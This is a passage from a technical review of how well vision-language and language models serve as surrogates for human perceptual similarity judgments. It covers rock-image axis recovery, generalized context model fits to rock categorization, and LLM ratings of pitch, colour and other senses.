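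Direct ratings also leave out some of what people respond to when they compare rocks. Nosofsky and colleagues built a model that predicted similarity ratings from 18 directly rated properties, and it explained 76.6% of the variance in the average ratings between kinds of rock. The eight-axis map explained 97.2%, but it had 2,874 free parameters, compared with 21 for the model based on direct ratings.

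### Axes from similarity ratings

Sanders and colleagues collected similarity ratings from nine vision-language models: GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout, four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and three sizes of Gemma 3. Each model rated all 64,620 pairs of rock images. For comparison, they calculated distances between embeddings from CLIP networks and from classifiers such as ResNet-50, which learn only to sort pictures into categories.

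The researchers then picked six representative models and used nonmetric MDS to make an eight-axis map from each one's ratings or distances. They used Procrustes analysis to align each map with the human one, scaling each axis separately, and then correlated the 360 rocks' positions on each axis between the two maps.

| Axis | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 3 27B | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
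|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Roughness | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Organization | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Chromaticity | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Red-green hue | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
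| Shape (unrated) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Every model recovers lightness, grain size and shininess well, even ResNet-50, which was not trained on text. The models recover roughness, organization and shape moderately well. Recovery of hue varies far more than that of any other axis, from 0.009 in ResNet-50 and 0.089 in CLIP to 0.745 in Qwen.

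Qwen has a slightly higher mean than GPT-4o across all eight axes, but only because of hue. Over the other seven, GPT-4o averages 0.81 and Qwen 0.76. The overall mean is therefore a poor guide for choosing a surrogate for a study of grain and shininess.

### Why ten axes recovered hue

GPT-4o's weak result for hue depended on the number of axes in the map. When Sanders and colleagues made a ten-axis map from the same ratings and rotated it onto the eight human axes, the correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80. The correlation for chromaticity, the other colour axis, rose from 0.77 to 0.85. The correlations for the remaining axes changed by no more than about 0.03.

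A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's similarity ratings depend on three unrelated properties (lightness, camera distance and hue), and classical MDS gives them eigenvalues of 10, 3 and 2. People use only lightness and hue. An analyst who keeps only two axes for the model, because people have two, gets a map of lightness and camera distance. No rotation of that map will produce hue, so its correlation with the human hue axis is 0. Keeping three axes from the same ratings raises the correlation to 1.

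Nonmetric MDS doesn't drop axes this neatly, but it also has to leave out whatever contributes least to the order of the distances. GPT-4o's ratings probably contain distinctions that people don't make, or make less strongly, and with only eight axes these would have displaced some of the hue information. The researchers describe the hue information as spread over additional directions, but they don't identify what took its place.

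The two extra axes also give the rotation more freedom, which could raise the correlation by chance. With 360 rocks, however, two random axes would explain only about 0.6% more of the variance in hue. The actual increase was from 10% to 64%, so GPT-4o's ratings must have contained information about hue.

A low correlation in an eight-axis map is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the axis. The number eight came from the human data, where choosing it was already a matter of judgment. The BIC favored six axes for the human ratings, so an analyst who followed it might have found no separate hue axis in people either. Nosofsky and Osth point out that researchers have no agreed method for choosing the number of axes for complex natural images. In their study of everyday objects, the BIC favored two axes, while the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters less, favored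 four.

The rotation can also hide an axis. Procrustes finds the one rotation that minimizes the total error over all eight axes, so it tends to favor axes on which the rocks are widely spread. Nosofsky and colleagues note that rotating a map separately for each attribute gives higher correlations. On hue, CLIP and ResNet-50 scored below the level that a separate regression would reach by chance, about 0.15, which suggests that the shared rotation did little to fit hue.

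Sanders and colleagues report the ten-axis result only for GPT-4o. CLIP and ResNet-50 may lack a hue axis, or they may have one that did not show up with eight axes and a shared rotation. A fairer test would fit hue separately in maps with different numbers of axes, then check the fit on held-out rocks.

### How much the correlations prove

The models' axes were probably compared with the human eight-axis map, which is the target given in both the plots of GPT-4o's results and the ten-axis table. The caption of the main table refers instead to human-rated dimensions, but nobody rated the eighth axis. If the map was the target, the 0.70 for roughness measures agreement with an axis that itself correlates with people's roughness ratings at only 0.65.

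The researchers also fitted the alignment and calculated the correlations on the same 360 rocks. This matters less than it would in a small study, because the rotation and the eight scales together have only 36 adjustable numbers. But it means the names and directions of the axes came from the human data.

Agreement on individual pairs is harder to judge. Most models correlated highly with people's average ratings between kinds of rock, but only modestly with their ratings of individual pairs of pictures. Sanders and colleagues attribute the lower correlations to noise in the human ratings, and the published data support this explanation. Different students' ratings of the same pair had a variance of about 4.0 in the 30-rock study, while all the ratings in the 360-rock study had a variance of about 5.3. If the noise was similar in both studies, only about a quarter of the variance in single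 ratings reflects real differences between pairs. Even a perfect surrogate would then correlate at about 0.5 with the ratings for pairs rated by one person, and at about 0.64 for pairs rated by two.

The averages between kinds are far more reliable, since each one includes 253 human ratings, but they hide differences within a kind. The axis correlations use individual rocks, but they also hide some of these differences, because most of the variance lies between kinds. Based on the average and spread that Nosofsky and colleagues published for each attribute and kind of rock, the between-kind share is about 72% for lightness and 73% for grain size. A surrogate that gave every rock the average value for its kind would therefore correlate with people's ratings at about 0.85 on both attributes.

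GPT-4o's scores for grain size, 0.86 in the map and 0.89 when it was asked directly, are not far above this level. The students knew nothing about rock types, but GPT-4o was trained on much of the internet and may well recognize granite and use learned facts about it to judge grain size. Correlations within each rock type would show whether it does this, but neither study reports them.

Human data for a better test already exist. White and colleagues had people arrange the 12 pictures of each kind of rock on a screen, which provides similarity data for all 1,980 pairs within the same kind. A model could rate those pairs with a small fraction of the requests needed for the full set.

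### Why some axes are weaker

Disagreement among the human raters explains little of the weaker results. Across the ten directly rated attributes, GPT-4o did tend to score lower where individual people agreed less with the panel (the two sets of correlations in the table correlate at about 0.7), but averaging over 20 people removes most of the noise. For organization, where people agreed least, a perfect model could still have scored 0.97, and GPT-4o's best score was 0.67. Disagreement also can't explain the weak hue axes, because people agreed about hue almost as well as they did about lightness.

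Noise is a more plausible explanation for the map's weaker axes, because the human map was built from few ratings per pair. In the 30-rock study, where each average included ratings from 71 students, the roughness axis correlated with people's roughness ratings at 0.75, compared with 0.65 for the 360 rocks. The organization axis correlated at 0.81, compared with 0.69. Some of this improvement must be chance, since eight axes can fit 30 rocks more easily than 360. Sanders and colleagues don't report a noise ceiling for each axis, so the size of noise's effect is unknown.

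People's ratings of roughness and grain size correlate at 0.86, because coarse-grained rocks usually have rough surfaces. The axes of the map are at right angles, so if one follows grain size closely, another can capture only part of roughness. This may explain why every model scored lower on roughness than on grain size, though GPT-4o's direct ratings of roughness were also fairly weak.

The results only partly support Dickson and colleagues' suggestion that abstract attributes are harder because they belong to one field. Lightness means the same thing for rocks, cars and shirts, while pegmatitic structure has no obvious counterpart outside geology. But GPT-4o scored 0.85 on porphyritic texture and 0.82 on conchoidal fracture, which are just as specialized, and it did worst on organization and roughness, which are ordinary words.

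GPT-4 may have interpreted "organization" differently from people. In the rocks it got most wrong, the researchers found that it gave high ratings when small parts of a rock were neatly arranged, while people seemed to judge the rock as a whole. GPT-4o's similarity ratings support this explanation. They produced an organization axis that correlated with the human one at 0.80, compared with 0.61 when the researchers asked about organization by name. The two correlations use different human measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the similarity task avoided a misunderstanding of the word.

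Hue shows the opposite pattern. GPT-4o's direct ratings of hue scored 0.84, but its eight-axis map scored only 0.32. The model can evidently distinguish red rocks from green ones, so the most likely explanation is that hue has little weight in its similarity ratings. The ten-axis result supports this explanation. Hue probably matters little to people too, since many of the rocks are close to grey and neutral rocks fall in the middle of the hue axis. A small difference in weight could therefore keep hue out of a model's first eight axes.

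More recent evidence also makes blindness to hue an unlikely explanation. *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* tested Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B on more than 68,000 trials, such as picking the odd colour out. A formula designed to match how people perceive colour differences predicted the models' performance better than distances between raw pixel values did. However, the rock studies used neither model, and telling colours apart is a different task from deciding how much colour should count in a similarity rating.

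Researchers can correct a low weight if the axis is in the map, which for GPT-4o requires keeping ten axes instead of eight. A misunderstanding of what organization means is harder to correct, since longer definitions and extra example images didn't help.

### Newer models and other images

No one appears to have published a repeat of the axis comparison with a 2026 model, or with pictures of anything other than rocks. Sanders and colleagues call for tests in other domains. Their research group's web page at Indiana University, *Learning from infant perspective*, describes both rock studies and ongoing work to train models on the full distribution of people's attribute ratings, but lists no newer replication. The models in the table are now well behind the best available, so their scores probably understate what current models can do, though it is unknown by how much and on which axes.

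Studies of single attributes offer some indirect evidence. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026), Claude and Qwen models' rankings of images by colourfulness correlated with people's at 0.93, and a GPT model's at 0.77. Agreement with people on contrast varied more between models. The reported p-values correspond to rankings of only seven images, so the differences between models could easily be due to chance.

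In the closest large test, *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026), people saw three computer-generated images and picked the odd one out in a particular respect, such as colour, pose or lighting. The test set has 2,000 triplets and over 20,000 questions, with up to five people answering each. The models rated how similar each pair of images was in the same respect, from 0 to 10, and the researchers used these ratings to work out the odd one out.

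Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing models, which also included GPT-5.4. It agreed with a randomly chosen person 58.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. DreamSim, an older program that measures overall similarity regardless of the question, reached 50.5%. Specifying which respect to judge therefore gained Gemini only about eight points over DreamSim.

The researchers compare this with a human consensus of 67.5%, but that figure overstates how often two people agree. They calculated it by drawing two votes at random from those cast on each question, sometimes drawing the same person's vote twice. Correcting for this, with an average of 4.7 votes per question, lowers the estimate to about 59%. Gemini was therefore about as good as one additional person, much like GPT-4o with the rocks.

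A model can do better than one person by predicting the majority's answer. Wang and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding, on over 900,000 human judgments, which brought its agreement with people to 64.7%. The trained model still had trouble judging one respect separately from the others. When asked to compare only the number of objects, it rated a pair of ducks as more similar to another pair of ducks than to pairs of other things.

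## The generalized context model: predicting human categorization from a model's space

A surrogate's map can have the right axes and still fail to predict what people do with the items. The usual test for categorization is the generalized context model (GCM), which uses the items' coordinates to calculate how often people who have learned some categories will put each item in each category. Sanders and colleagues ran the GCM on maps made from people's ratings of rocks and from several models' ratings. The map from GPT-4o's ratings predicted people's choices better than the map from people's own ratings.

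### From prototypes to stored examples

In the 1970s, many psychologists believed that people learn a category by forming a prototype, a mental summary of its central tendency. In a typical experiment, people learned to sort a set of patterns and were then tested on new ones, including the prototype. They classified the prototype about as well as the patterns they had studied, and better than the other new patterns. After several days, they had forgotten more about the studied patterns than about the prototype.

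In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) argued that memories of individual examples might be enough to produce these results. In their context model, a new item reminds people of similar examples. The probability of choosing a category is the item's summed similarity to that category's examples, divided by its summed similarity to all the examples. A prototype resembles many of the studied examples, so people can classify it well even though they have no memory of it.

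The context model multiplies similarities instead of adding them. Two items have a similarity from 0 to 1 on each dimension, and their overall similarity is the product of these numbers. A mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but it isn't alive, and a similarity near 0 on that one dimension brings the whole product close to 0.

This rule predicts that one close match to a stored example should help more than two moderate matches, a prediction that additive theories, including prototype theory, don't share. Suppose that each mismatch multiplies similarity by s = 0.3. If an item differs from one stored example in one respect and from another in three, its summed similarity is s + s³ = 0.327. If it differs from each of them in two respects, the sum is only 2s² = 0.18, although the total number of mismatches is still four. Medin and Schaffer ran four experiments with geometric forms and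 schematic faces, and the context model consistently accounted for the results better than the additive theories.

### The equations

In 1986 Nosofsky extended the context model to items that vary continuously, so that it could use coordinates from multidimensional scaling. The GCM first calculates the distance between a test item i and a stored example j:

d_ij = √[ Σ w_m (x_im − x_jm)² ]

This is the weighted distance from INDSCAL, with x_im as item i's coordinate on axis m and w_m as the attention weight for that axis. Shepard's law then converts distance to similarity:

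s_ij = exp(−c d_ij)

In the GCM, c is called the sensitivity. When it is high, only the closest examples have much influence. Adding the similarities to all the stored examples of category J gives S_J, and the probability of choosing J is

P(J | i) = (1 − ε) S_J^γ / Σ S_K^γ + ε/M

where the sum runs over all M categories. The guessing rate ε is the share of trials on which people choose at random. The response-scaling parameter γ controls how consistently they choose the category with the highest summed similarity. At γ = 1 they choose categories in proportion to the sums, and at higher values they favor the leading category more strongly.

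If each category had only one stored example, c and γ would have the same effect, because raising exp(−cd) to the power γ gives exp(−γcd). With several examples their effects differ, because c also determines how much the nearest example outweighs the others within its own category.

The context model's multiplication rule follows from the GCM if distance is the sum of weighted differences along the axes, because exp(−c(a + b)) equals exp(−ca) × exp(−cb). Sanders and colleagues used straight-line distance, for which the rule doesn't hold exactly.

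### Why the length of an axis matters

Suppose a test item lies at (0, 0). Category A has examples at (1, 0) and (2, 0), and category B has examples at (0, 1) and (0, 2). Let c = 1 and γ = 1, with no guessing.

| Attention weights | Distances to A | Distances to B | Summed similarity to A | Summed similarity to B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.71, 1.41 | 0.71, 1.41 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
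| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.95, 1.90 | 0.32, 0.63 | 0.54 | 1.26 | 0.70 |

With equal weights, the two categories are equally likely. Giving most of the weight to the first axis makes A's examples seem farther away and B's closer, which raises the probability of B to 0.70. Raising γ to 2 would increase that probability to 0.85, while adding a guessing rate of 0.1 instead would reduce it from 0.70 to 0.68.

A map with the wrong proportions has the same effect as the wrong weights. Suppose people weight the axes equally and choose B half the time, but a surrogate's map makes the first axis three times too long, with A's examples at (3, 0) and (6, 0). Each of the surrogate's axes correlates perfectly with the matching human axis. Yet with c = 1 and no weights, the GCM predicts that people will choose B 91% of the time. Changing c doesn't fix this, because c scales both axes equally, and the predicted share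 for B stays above half at any c above 0. Weights of 0.1 on the first axis and 0.9 on the second fix it by making the distances to A and B equal again.

A researcher needs human choices to fit such weights. The weights stretch a map only along its existing axes, so if each axis mixes lightness and grain, the researcher has to rotate the map first.

Nosofsky introduced the weights because people attend to different things in different tasks. *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization* made a map of 16 stimuli from the errors people made when identifying each one. The GCM then used that single map to predict performance in four categorization tasks with the same stimuli. The predictions were accurate only if the attention weights could change from task to task.

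### Objections to exemplar models

Some experiments seemed to show people following a rule or comparing items with a prototype, which led other researchers to propose that people have several category-learning systems. Nosofsky and Johansen replied in 2000 that a single exemplar model could reproduce many of these results if attention and sensitivity change with the task. For example, if people give nearly all their attention to lightness, the GCM's predictions will be much like those of a rule about lightness.

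This reply makes the GCM harder to disprove, because a model with adjustable weights can imitate many others. A fit is more convincing when the map comes from a different task and the GCM has few free parameters. Nosofsky has also combined exemplars with logical rules, in a 2022 paper with Mingjia Hu listed on his home page.

Like the generalized context model, kernel methods in machine learning classify new items by comparing them with stored examples, and they generalize well if the measure of similarity suits the task. This is evidence against critics' argument that a list of remembered examples should generalize poorly because it contains no abstraction.

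The GCM predicts that people will extend a category more widely as they see more examples of it, because the summed similarity grows. *Is Generalization General?* contrasts this with a Bayesian theory by Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths, which predicts that people will extend the category less widely as examples accumulate within a narrow range. If the category were broad, some examples should have fallen outside that range, so each new one inside it is evidence for a tighter boundary. Experiments have found both patterns, and one group of researchers attributes the difference to whether people are generalizing from one category or two. The disagreement matters less when all the categories have the same number of examples, because most of the added similarity cancels out when the GCM divides by the total across categories.

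*REFRESH* points out that most models of categorization start with separate dimensions and don't explain how people learn them. The GCM has this gap too. A similarity map built from human or surrogate ratings supplies the dimensions but doesn't explain how people learn them.

Medin (2010) criticized the design of decades of categorization experiments. He noted that nearly all the studies of adults used exactly two categories and tasks that people could finish within an hour, and that the stimuli tended to be figures that meant little to the participants. In *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar similarly point out that attempts to decide between exemplar and prototype models relied almost entirely on simplified artificial categories.

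Research with rocks answers part of this criticism because the participants have to learn many real categories whose members vary widely. *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning* found that the GCM could predict overall accuracy for different categories of rock, which categories people confused, and how performance on individual types of item changed with the examples people had studied.

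### Predicting how people classify igneous rocks

Sanders and colleagues used data from an experiment in which people learned to classify 120 igneous rocks into ten categories. The data consist of the proportion of responses in each category for each rock, 1,200 values in total. The researchers first fitted a "core" GCM with equal weights on all eight axes of the map and only three free parameters (c, γ and ε).

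They then fitted a fuller version with 16 parameters, which had attention weights and five additional dimensions. They compared the fits using the percentage of variance explained and a form of the BIC based on likelihood:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln N

L is the probability that the fitted GCM gives to people's actual responses, k is the number of parameters, and N is the number of responses. A lower score is better. The published scores imply that N is about 13,300, or about 110 responses per rock.

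| Source of the map | Variance explained, 3 parameters | BIC | Variance explained, 16 parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.5% | 29,147 | 92.1% | 25,945 |
| GPT-4o, "encourage middle" prompt | 89.5% | 27,134 | 92.8% | 25,730 |
| GPT-4o, baseline prompt | 89.1% | 27,271 | 92.7% | 25,755 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.0% | 28,221 | 91.8% | 26,113 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.7% | 31,209 | 89.4% | 26,713 |
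| Gemma 3 27B | 74.4% | 32,088 | 89.4% | 26,985 |
| CLIP | 72.9% | 32,792 | 89.0% | 27,533 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.0% | 40,901 | 84.0% | 28,452 |

With three parameters, GPT-4o's map explains 6 percentage points more of the variance than the human map, and Llama 4 Scout's explains 2.5 points more. Rewording the prompt changed the BIC by 137, while the difference between GPT-4o's map and the human map is about 2,000, so the wording of the prompt does not account for GPT-4o's lead.

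The percentages of variance explained are less impressive than they look, because much of the variance is the difference between right and wrong categories. Suppose people classify rocks correctly 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 25 points between rocks, and the response percentages for the wrong categories have a standard deviation of 8 points. Predicting 60% for the correct category and 4.4% for each of the others, for every rock, would explain about 70% of the variance without any information about what the rocks look like. If the real data are similar, CLIP's 72.9% is a weak result, and the 6-point difference between the human map and GPT-4o's is a large share of the remaining variance.

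Qwen's result shows that axes that correlate well with the human map's don't guarantee good predictions. Its map had the highest mean axis correlation with the human map, yet in a GCM with three parameters it explained 7.8 percentage points less of the variance in people's choices than the human map did. One likely reason is that the relative lengths of its axes were wrong. Sanders and colleagues rescaled each axis before calculating the correlations, which removed any such errors, but the core GCM has no weights to correct them.

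The mean axis correlation also weights hue and lightness equally, and Qwen's lead depended entirely on hue. If people made little use of hue when classifying these rocks, matching hue more closely would hardly improve the predictions. The correlations also covered all 360 rocks, while the classification data cover only the igneous ones.

In the fuller GCM, Qwen's shortfall drops from 7.8 points to 2.7. This fits the idea that its axes had the wrong lengths, but the fuller version introduced the weights and the new dimensions at the same time, so we can't tell how much the weights contributed. The weights may also have helped the human map more than the models' maps. The human map's axes already corresponded to named properties such as lightness, while Sanders and colleagues appear to have fitted the GCM to the models' unrotated maps, whose axes may mix several properties.

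ResNet-50 may have done poorly specifically because it places rocks of the same type, such as two pieces of granite, too far apart. The GCM would then underestimate how often people classify those rocks correctly. The image networks that Carstensen and colleagues tested also placed very similar pictures too far apart.

### What similarity ratings leave out

The five additional dimensions come from earlier work on the human map. *Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars* (2019) tested the GCM on people who had learned the rocks under four training conditions. Adding a few parameters to adjust for a limitation of the map greatly improved the predictions in all four conditions.

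Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues (2020), in *Search for the Missing Dimensions*, attributed the problem to properties that are crucial for classifying rocks but missing from the similarity map. As before, adding ratings of these properties greatly improved the GCM's predictions. Sanders and colleagues used five such properties: porphyritic texture, pegmatitic structure, conchoidal fracture, holes and physical layers.

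People learning to name rocks soon find that holes identify pumice and start looking for them, but people rating how similar two rocks are have no particular reason to do so. The similarity map therefore places pieces of pumice too far apart to predict how reliably people recognize them after training.

In the GCM, each added dimension contributes to distance in the same way as the original axes:

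d_ij = √[ Σ w_m (x_im − x_jm)² + Σ w_n (r_in − r_jn)² ]

The first sum runs over the map's eight axes and the second over the five added dimensions, where r_in is rock i's rating on dimension n. Including the 13 weights, the model has 16 parameters.

These dimensions are relevant to another of Medin's criticisms, that researchers assumed only attention could change how people represent the stimuli. Attention weights can make lightness count for more, but they can't add a missing axis for holes to the map. A defender of the GCM could fairly reply that it is a theory of how people use stored examples and doesn't require all the dimensions to come from similarity ratings. But researchers who add dimensions wherever the predictions fail need to test the revised model on new data.

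Researchers could get some of the missing ratings from a model by asking for each property by name, as Dickson and colleagues did for three of the five. But in Sanders and colleagues' test, the fuller GCM used the earlier study's ratings of the five properties with every map, so the 92.8% for GPT-4o doesn't show how well a space made entirely from model ratings would do.

With the added dimensions and weights, GPT-4o's lead over the human map shrinks from 6 points to 0.7, and Llama 4 Scout falls slightly behind the human map. The lead shrinks only partly because both fits are close to 100%, since GPT-4o's map left 36% less variance unexplained than the human map with three parameters but only 9% less with 16. The added dimensions or the weights could therefore give the human map most of the advantage that GPT-4o's map had.

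### Less noise, or recognition of rock types?

Sanders and colleagues propose that GPT-4o's ratings are a "denoised" version of human perception. A model trained on vast numbers of images and texts might capture the structure people's perceptions share more clearly than one or two human ratings per pair.

The human map probably contains errors. In *Using Deep-Learning Representations of Complex Natural Stimuli as Input to Psychological Models*, Sanders and Nosofsky (2018) trained image networks to estimate rocks' positions on the map. Among the networks' mistakes on the roughness axis, they found several bumpy or wavy rocks that were on the smooth side of the human map. Errors like these would make the map worse at predicting people's choices.

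But the ratings are less sparse than the average of about 1.8 per pair suggests. Each rock appeared in hundreds of pairs, so roughly 650 ratings helped determine its eight coordinates. Consistency alone doesn't improve predictions much, since the distances from ResNet-50 contain no random noise and produced the worst predictions.

Sanders and colleagues' other evidence is indirect. They cite a large set of replications in which language models produced cleaner data and larger effects than the original human studies, but a model that exaggerates differences would also produce these results. They also cite research in which people preferred AI-generated art when they didn't know its origin, which has little to do with similarity ratings.

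Another possible explanation, which Sanders and colleagues don't discuss, is that GPT-4o recognizes the types of rock. If it can tell that two pictures both show pumice, it may rate them as more alike than untrained people would, which would bring rocks of the same type closer together on its map. The people in the classification experiment had learned the types, so a map that partly reflects those types would predict their choices better, even if it were less accurate about how the rocks looked to them before training. This is an inference from the pattern of results, and no direct test supports it yet.

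Sanders and Nosofsky's study shows how much such a change could help. They trained people on two pictures of each of ten rock types, then tested them on new pictures. In the two conditions with only igneous or only metamorphic rocks, people classified about 60% of the new pictures correctly. To predict these results, the researchers gave the GCM one sensitivity for pairs of the same type (c_w) and another for pairs of different types (c_b), because many types have distinctive features that the map lacks.

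For example, suppose a rock lies at distance 1 from two examples of its own type and at distance 1.2 from two examples of another. With both sensitivities at 1, the GCM predicts that people will classify it correctly 55% of the time. Lowering c_w to 0.7 raises this to 62%. This version of the GCM explained 97% of the variance in average accuracy, although there were only six averages to fit. The fit is this good partly because the researchers specify which pairs belong to the same type. A surrogate that recognizes rock types would bring the same information into the map unnoticed.

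The fuller GCM's results fit this explanation somewhat better than the denoising one. Holes and fractures are good clues to a rock's type, so adding them to the human map should make up for much of the advantage GPT-4o got from recognition. If the main problem were noise in the positions of individual rocks, stretching the axes wouldn't correct it. But the added ratings could reduce the effect of the noisy map on the predictions, so the results don't rule out denoising.

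GPT-4o also can't be relying on recognition alone. A map of only the rock types wouldn't show which types people confuse, and in the invented example above, the correct answers alone explained about 70% of the variance. GPT-4o might give more weight to visible features such as holes without knowing what the rocks are called. That would help its predictions in the same way as recognition, but would be more useful for rocks it can't name.

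The human map came from metric MDS and the models' maps came from nonmetric MDS, which also weakens the comparison. The two methods can space the same items differently, and the GCM depends on the actual distances, so some of GPT-4o's advantage could come from the scaling method.

### How to separate the explanations

The least expensive check needs no new participants. Researchers could put GPT-4o's ratings on the same scale as people's, add as much random noise as the human ratings contain, keep only one or two ratings per pair, and make a new map with the method that produced the human one. If the new map predicted only about as well as the human map, noise and the scaling method would be enough to explain GPT-4o's advantage. If it still did much better, GPT-4o's ratings must contain something else that helps.

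Collecting better human ratings would test the denoising explanation more directly. The 120 igneous rocks form 7,140 pairs, so 30 ratings per pair would take about 214,000 ratings. At the workload and pay in Izydorczyk and Bröder's study, this would require about 1,360 people and cost £3,400, before exclusions. If denoising is the right explanation, the three-parameter GCM alone should predict people's choices about as well from a map of these ratings as from GPT-4o's map. If the human map still predicts much less well, noise wasn't the main problem.

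The same ratings would show whether GPT-4o treats rocks of the same type differently. Researchers could check whether it rates the 660 same-type pairs, out of 7,140, higher than different-type pairs that people rate as equally similar. They could also ask it to name each rock. If GPT-4o rates same-type pairs higher because it recognizes the rocks, it should do so mainly when it names both correctly. If it is responding to holes or fractures, the higher ratings should occur wherever those features are visible, whatever names it gives.

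The strongest test would have new participants learn categories that cut across geological types, such as light, coarse rocks of several types in one group and dark, shiny rocks in another. If GPT-4o's map represents what people see more accurately, it should still predict their choices better than a map built from the original human ratings. If its advantage comes from information about rock types, that advantage should disappear and might even reverse, because the map would place rocks that people had learned to separate close together.

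## Colour, sound and taste judged from text

In the rock studies, the models rated the same pictures that people saw. Language models can also rate things described only in text, such as a colour given by its code or a tone given by its frequency. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) began this line of research in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre, the quality that makes a violin sound different from a trumpet.

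### Six sets of ratings

The researchers described the data in each prompt, asked for a similarity rating from 0 to 1, and gave three example pairs with people's ratings. They collected ten ratings per pair from each model, averaged them, and correlated the averages with the human data.

For pitch and consonants, the researchers collected new ratings from 55 and 64 people, so the models could not have seen these data in training. The other four sets came from published studies. Two of those, loudness and taste, contained no ratings, only records of how often people mistook one item for another. The researchers converted the mistakes into similarities:

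s_xy = √[ p_xy p_yx / (p_xx p_yy) ]

Here p_xy is the probability that people take x for y, and p_xx is the probability that they identify x correctly. If people identify each of two tastes correctly 80% of the time and mistake each for the other 10% of the time, the similarity is 0.1/0.8, or 0.125.

| Set | Items | Pairs | Best model | Correlation with people | Split-half reliability of the human data |
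|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 | 300 | GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Loudness | 8 | 28 | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | unknown |
| Colour | 14 | 91 | GPT-4 | 0.84 | unknown |
| Consonants | 16 | 120 | GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Taste | 10 | 45 | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | unknown |
| Timbre | 12 | 66 | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | unknown |

For consonants, GPT-4's correlation of 0.57 with human ratings is close to the human reliability of 0.63, so it did nearly as well as a second panel of the same size would have. But the noise ceiling is √0.63, or 0.79, so GPT-4 still had room to improve.

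The reliability is low because people agree less, or are less consistent, about how alike two consonants sound. A shortage of ratings doesn't explain it, since each pair of consonants received roughly 29, about twice as many as each pair of tones.

The low score for timbre is harder to explain away, because the human averages are probably fairly reliable. They combine judgments from 1,217 people in five earlier studies. Giving a model the sound itself doesn't guarantee a better match. *Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?* (2025) took four models that process both audio and text and compared their ratings of instruments on descriptive words with people's ratings. For Chinese instruments, the best model's ratings of each instrument across those words had an average correlation of only 0.16 with the human ratings.

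### The pitch helix and the colour wheel

Pitch has two aspects, which *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?* (2026) calls height and class. Height corresponds to frequency, and class is a note's place in the twelve-note octave, such as C or F sharp. Going up an octave doubles the frequency but returns to the same class, and listeners hear the two notes as similar. A helix can represent both aspects, with height running upwards and class running around each turn, so every C lies directly above the previous one.

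Marjieh and colleagues found that the models rated tones as less similar the further apart they were, except for a jump in similarity at 12 semitones, or one octave. People's ratings showed the same pattern. Multidimensional scaling of GPT-3's ratings produced a helix with one turn per octave. The helix is smoother than the ratings because the researchers first replaced each rating with the average for all pairs the same distance apart, which reduced 300 values to 24.

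The jump at the octave is better evidence than the correlation of 0.92, because only 13 of the 300 pairs are exactly an octave apart. Suppose people's similarity ratings fell in a straight line from 1 to 0 over two octaves, except that octave pairs were 0.3 higher. A program that only counted semitones would miss the jump at the octave and still correlate with these ratings at 0.97. The correlation for loudness has a similar weakness. The eight tones differed only in their decibel level, so a model could do well just by subtracting one number from the other.

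When mapped, GPT-4's colour ratings formed the familiar colour wheel. The human data covered only 14 colours, so for this map the researchers added nine intermediate colours that no person had rated. GPT-4's ratings also grouped consonants by place of articulation, which is where in the vocal tract a speaker blocks the air. For example, p, b and m all use the lips.

### Perception recorded in language, or textbook knowledge?

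A model could match people's ratings because ordinary writing contains many traces of how things look and sound, or because the model learned the theory from music textbooks, phonetics courses and guides to web design. Marjieh and colleagues ran several controls relevant to these explanations.

The researchers first shifted each frequency by 0.1 semitones so that it no longer matched published tables of musical notes. GPT-4's correlation with people rose slightly, from 0.92 to 0.95. GPT-4 therefore wasn't simply looking up exact frequencies, but it could still have rounded each one to the nearest note, which is easy when the shift is a tenth of the gap between notes, or used the standard formula that converts frequency to pitch.

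For colour, they replaced the hex codes with other descriptions:

| What GPT-4 received for each colour | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Hex code | 0.84 |
| Colour name, such as "amber" | 0.79 |
| Image | 0.77 |
| Words that people associated with the colour | 0.53 |

The results with colour names show that GPT-4 didn't need to do arithmetic on the hex codes. Images did no better than text, but GPT-4 rated each pair of images only once and without example ratings, so the comparison is uneven. The associated words came from 17 people who looked at the colours and described them. The results with these words show that they carry information about colour similarity, but not that GPT-4 uses them when given a hex code.

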